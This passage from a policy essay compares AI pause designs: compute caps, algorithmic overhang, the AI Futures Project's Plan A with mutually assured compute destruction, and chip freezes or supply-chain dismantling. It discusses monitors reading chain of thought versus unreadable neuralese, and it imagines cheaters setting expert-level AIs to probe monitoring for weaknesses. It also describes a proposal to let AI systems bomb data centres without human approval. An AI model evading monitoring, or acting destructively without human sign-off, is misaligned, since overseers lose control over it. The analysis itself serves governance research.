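In the last row, new methods use up the entire allowance, so the stored gain does not change. A government that wanted to use up the overhang while lifting research restrictions would have to accept faster growth. There is some room for this, because the ordinary pace before a pause was about 12-fold a year. Releasing the 1,500-fold overhang from the five-year example with growing chips would take 6.7 years at threefold a year and 2.9 years at the ordinary pace, if the limit on growth also covered new methods and new chips.

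The first steps could be quick if the cap had been very low. With methods 16 times as efficient, a new model would match Grok 4 only when the cap reached about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Until then, raising the cap would let more developers build models of a kind that already exists, which has its own dangers but doesn't advance the frontier. Smaller steps would matter most after that.

A timetable fixed years in advance could still go wrong, because some methods become more valuable at larger scale. With the uneven method described earlier, tripling the cap would raise effective compute about fivefold. Regulators could therefore test the models from each step before choosing the size of the next, which they can't do if everyone scales up at once.

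### If the pause collapses

Raising the cap in steps works only while developers and governments still obey the rules. AI Impacts lists several ways a cap might end. It could expire on a set date or when a condition is met, and legislators can plan for both by writing the steps into the original law. But a government could also repeal the cap after a frightening advance abroad, or a court could strike it down. The steps would then end too, and developers could use everything that had built up. In the five-year example, they could train with 1,600 times the permitted compute if the cap had been lowered as algorithms improved, or 100 times if it had stayed fixed.

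The draft treaty tries to make a sudden exit harder. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, and during that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still use force against it after it left if it tried to build a superintelligence. A country that kept to these terms would still know the new methods when it left, but it wouldn't have the chips to use them at scale. The obvious weakness is that the terms rely on the departing country to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

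They mention stronger measures that would not depend on goodwill. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or all new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. A country that left the agreement would lose its computing power unless it could defeat the mechanism. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop chip controls secure enough to resist a government trying to break them covertly.

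## Holding back software or holding back hardware

A switch that lets one country shut off another's chips would let governments keep far more chips running during a slowdown, because anyone who broke the rules couldn't count on being able to use them. The AI Futures Project builds Plan A around this idea. Under the plan, AI keeps improving for about ten years, mostly because companies get more chips, while governments hold back new methods. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests the reverse, freezing the stock of chips and letting methods improve slowly. Other critics would restrict the chip supply much more severely or dismantle it.

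### How Plan A works

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments start by taking joint control of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them. They trace existing chips through sales records, expecting to find 98.5% of them, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. Equipment to monitor what each other's chips are doing would take one or two years to get ready.

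Private companies keep training models in these data centres, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Regulators steer the companies towards improving their models mainly through larger training runs. By the mid-2030s the models match the best human experts. The governments then hold the ceiling there for several years while AI systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

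The planners expect any deal to break down eventually, so they don't propose a complete halt. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the Iran deal barely lasted two years. They want the slowdown to produce something useful before the deal breaks down.

They prefer chips to methods mainly because governments can count chips and, in an emergency, destroy them, but can't take back a method once it has reached a covert project. Regulators would still allow some progress in methods, preferably the kinds that spread least easily, such as huge libraries of practice tasks, software designed for particular chips, and techniques that help only in large training runs.

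Larger models may also be easier to align. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and monitors can read this chain of thought. A company short of chips might instead get more ability out of a smaller model by using neuralese, where the model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. With plenty of chips, it could train a massive model that still reasons in words. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage, but it is still a forecast because nobody has trained models at the scale Plan A requires.

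### Publishing methods that nobody may use

Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithmic research, but not their trained models. The planners expect this to slow research, because a company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to pay for the next one. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a reader compared published methods to a public good, which markets tend to undersupply, and a member of the team replied that this was intended. The reader also pointed out that companies might turn to research that only they can use because it depends on their own data or hardware.

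Publication could even encourage research, because scientists like to publish. DeepMind and the early OpenAI let their staff publish partly to attract recruits. When an interviewer raised this point with Romeo Dean, one of the planners, he found it compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

The scenario gives an example of such regulation. In 2031 a Chinese company publishes early results on continual learning, which would let a model acquire new skills while in use. That would be very valuable but would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before its release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until both agree to a ban.

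After the ban, laboratories everywhere know about a promising method that none of them may use. Known efficiency has risen but efficiency in use has not, so the methods term in the overhang formula has grown. Suppose published research improves efficiency 1.7-fold a year, and regulators forbid the methods responsible for half of that gain, measured logarithmically. After ten years, the forbidden methods would make anyone who broke the deal about 14 times as efficient.

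Publication makes this stock easier to measure, because under Plan A governments would have to guess only what covert projects had found, rather than what every laboratory was hiding. If one country broke out, its rivals could use the same published methods. But a reader of the plan worried that people would apply new techniques to open models they had already downloaded, outside the inspected data centres.

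The ban also depends on the two governments reaching agreement. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, the blogger 1a3orn objected that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying data centres. The team replied that it would welcome a better procedure, but that transparency and a credible threat would improve on the present situation even without one.

Another critic imagined an Indian company releasing a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the dataset has also made the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints, and by the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. The critic doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, a twofold slowdown would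 still allow a 243-fold gain in a decade.

The planners' *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* presents regulation as a minimum that bans only the most obviously dangerous research, based on evidence anyone can inspect. A narrow ban is easier to agree on and enforce, but it is hard to see how it could also keep methods from contributing much to progress. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research lists this as an open question. It suggests that governments may have to limit total compute instead if limiting large experiments doesn't slow software progress enough.

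### The threat to destroy data centres

The chips that accumulate under Plan A are the larger danger if the deal fails. Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040, assuming that each tenfold increase in compute makes it five times as fast. The post on further research gives a best guess of six times, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. That implies a speed-up of 36-fold in 2033, with a range from 12 to 64, and about 1,300-fold in 2040, with a range from 150 to 4,100, before allowing for work that nobody can speed up.

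Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and its chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States. If either country caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

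In his Forethought post, Davidson doubts that the victim would notice in time. An explosion that takes days could be over before inspectors were sure of it. Even if inspectors caught it halfway, the cheater might already have copied its new models and methods to a safe place, giving it a head start in rebuilding. The cheater could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Davidson would require AI models everywhere to refuse such work.

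An older proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, has a similar weakness. It relies on rival powers sabotaging any attempt to dominate through AI, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that its proponents underestimate the difficulties. Plan A gives inspectors much better access, but 1a3orn points out that they would still lack a clear signal. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence for a forbidden intelligence explosion might be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree. A government might also use the threat for unrelated reasons, for instance if its economy depended less on chips than its rival's.

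Destroying the data centres quickly could be difficult too. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shut-off mechanism, disrupt its rival's military and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres, but that doesn't help when a third power catches up. If Europe had some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither the United States nor China could destroy all of them alone, and China and Europe could cheat together.

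Davidson worries most that the victim would choose not to retaliate. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Plan A requires China to retaliate by destroying American data centres, but the same fear would stop China from doing so, because the United States would then destroy Chinese data centres.

Retaliation might also leave China further behind. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's working compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Both also store idle chips beyond the reach of the threat, in proportion to what they owned before the deal. The United States has 80% of these and China has 8%. Destroying the working chips would therefore cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth.

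The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. A government would carry out such an attack only if it remained convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was an unacceptable danger, and a new government might not share that conviction. Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy.

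The planners treat Davidson's criticism as constructive. In their post on further research, they suggest working out a version of Plan A that holds AI back mainly by limiting compute, which they say would be easier to enforce than the original.

### Freezing chips and letting methods improve

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better methods. If that deal broke down, nobody would have a vastly larger stock of chips to speed up research.

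The equation that Whitfill and colleagues use gives a rough idea of the difference. In it, efficiency A grows in proportion to X^λ / A^β, where X is experiment compute. Suppose β = 1 and λ = 0.95, and a deal lets the effective compute of the best legal models rise 100-fold before the deal collapses. If the whole rise came from chips, and X also rose 100-fold, efficiency would afterwards grow about 80 times as fast as before the deal. If the whole rise came from methods, A would have risen 100-fold with X unchanged, and efficiency would grow a hundredth as fast as before the deal, because researchers would have used up the easier ideas.

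Halving both constants gives a ninefold acceleration after growth in chips and a tenfold slowdown after growth in methods. The equation treats experiment compute as the only input to research, so it overstates the slowdown. Better methods would also produce better AI researchers and might let more of them run on each chip, though a fixed number of chips would still limit how many experiments they could do.

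The main drawback for safety is that companies would need neuralese, or something like it, while their most capable readable models were still fairly weak. Davidson replies that people will have to learn to align such systems eventually, unless they ban them forever. Highly capable readable models would help with that work under Plan A, while weaker ones would help under the alternative. But governments would find it easier to stop under the alternative if something went wrong.

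The other drawback, which Davidson also admits, is that better methods leak to covert projects and make up for their shortage of chips. To limit this, Davidson would improve security, favour methods that work only at large scale, and design software and chips together so that the best methods run badly on other hardware. Forethought's notes report good evidence that scale-dependent methods have been very important in the history of language models, which gives some support to favouring them.

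However, the covert project in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in a year, 12 times as many as it took to train Grok 4. A method would be useless to the project only if it needed even larger runs. The protection would work much better against a group with a few hundred chips.

A reader of the Forethought post thought software would also be less predictable than hardware and harder to govern. Someone might find a new paradigm that learns from far less data, and the two governments would still have to agree on which research was dangerous. Like Plan A, Davidson's plan needs regulators to control how fast methods improve, though the shortage of chips would help them.

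Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software because it keeps more options open. Over time, governments will learn whether they can detect cheating quickly and eliminate covert projects. If they began with software and found that they couldn't trust neuralese models, they could build more chips, although this would take a while. If they began with hardware and found that they couldn't verify the deal, they would have to persuade people to destroy extremely valuable data centres and factories.

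This argument applies to chips but not to methods. A government that chose software first and later regretted it could stop further research, but it couldn't take back methods that had already leaked. The option-value argument is therefore strongest if security is good enough to keep new methods inside the licensed companies.

### Restricting or dismantling the chip supply

Governments could also slow software progress by limiting the supply of chips, without deciding which methods to allow. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a commenter proposed a variant of Plan A called Plan A*, in which algorithmic research continues under heavy limits on compute. The commenter thought this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself. A defender of Plan A ranked the variant among about five plans that could compete with the original.

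The planners estimate that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion take six times as long. That roughly implies that stretching an explosion from one year to between 15 and 30 would require about 33 to 80 times less compute than the world would otherwise have had. Over the planners' 80% interval, the cut could be as small as 20-fold or as large as 500-fold. If the stock of compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, freezing it would achieve a 33- to 80-fold cut after about four to five years. Governments with less time than that would have to remove existing chips.

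Another commenter proposed going further and dismantling the whole supply chain. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many of their existing chips, the factories that make them, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest circuits. They would also destroy the equipment for building those machines and disperse the teams with the expertise. The commenter expected that if the deal later failed, rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate a new deal.

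China's efforts suggest this is plausible. According to another reader, China has been trying to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machine since about 2019. Reuters reported that a team of former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, completed a prototype in 2025, and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. By then the project would have taken nearly a decade, even with experienced staff and an existing supply chain. But AI systems could help with rebuilding, and knowing that it had been done before would help too.

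Research on chip design matters as well as the number of chips. One commenter warned that a long pause could do net harm if chips kept getting cheaper and more efficient. The commenter favoured banning such research and cutting manufacturing capacity, and expected hidden chips to become scarcer over time as some wore out, owners sold others to buy-back programmes, and whistleblowers revealed more. Governments could then let AI development resume with much less compute in the world and a lower maximum speed.

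Dismantling chips would not stop people from finding better methods. If research on small machines raised efficiency by only 20% a year, it would produce a 38-fold gain in 20 years. New chips would then be far more useful than the ones governments had destroyed, and the first country to rebuild its factories would benefit most.

A member of the AI Futures Project conceded that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but said a covert project would then matter more because nobody else would have much compute. The proposal's author put the chance that spies would discover such a project above 70%, and replied that countries willing to blow up their own chip factories would bomb it. A secretly built AI would also have few large data centres or robots to take over.

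The planners also argued that a deal would achieve less if people didn't use the time to develop and apply better AI. The proposal's author expected the world to become more peaceful and democratic during a long pause anyway, as Europe has since 1926. That is a lot to expect of a century, and Europe went through a catastrophic period in the middle of that one.

### Comparing the options

| Approach | What accumulates | Who could seize it | Can governments reverse it? |
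|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chips, and published methods that nobody may use | Countries with large data centres could use both, and covert projects could use the methods | They could destroy the chips at enormous cost, but not the methods |
| Chips frozen, methods improving slowly | Better methods, which developers use as regulators allow | Covert projects, if the methods leak | They could add chips later, but not recall leaked methods |
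| Chip supply heavily restricted | Better methods, probably more slowly | Covert projects, and any country that expands chip production first | They could expand production again, but not recall methods |
| Chip supply dismantled | Methods that work in small experiments | A covert project with working chips, or the first country to rebuild | They could rebuild in perhaps 10 to 20 years, but not recall methods |

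Plan A turns out worst if a deal collapses openly, because every large country would have many more chips than when the deal began. Freezing chips turns out worst if an undetected covert project steals good methods. As noted earlier, a defender of Plan A guessed that the deal had about a 50% chance of failing or seriously degrading before 2040, and that there was a 10% chance of an undetected covert project reaching expert level. These guesses favour freezing chips, but less strongly than they seem to, because they are for a world in which governments hold methods back. A covert project would have a better chance if methods improved freely.

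Freezing the stock of chips also gets harder the longer governments wait. At 2.5-fold growth a year, governments that waited two years would have to freeze a stock six times as large, or persuade its owners to destroy most of it.
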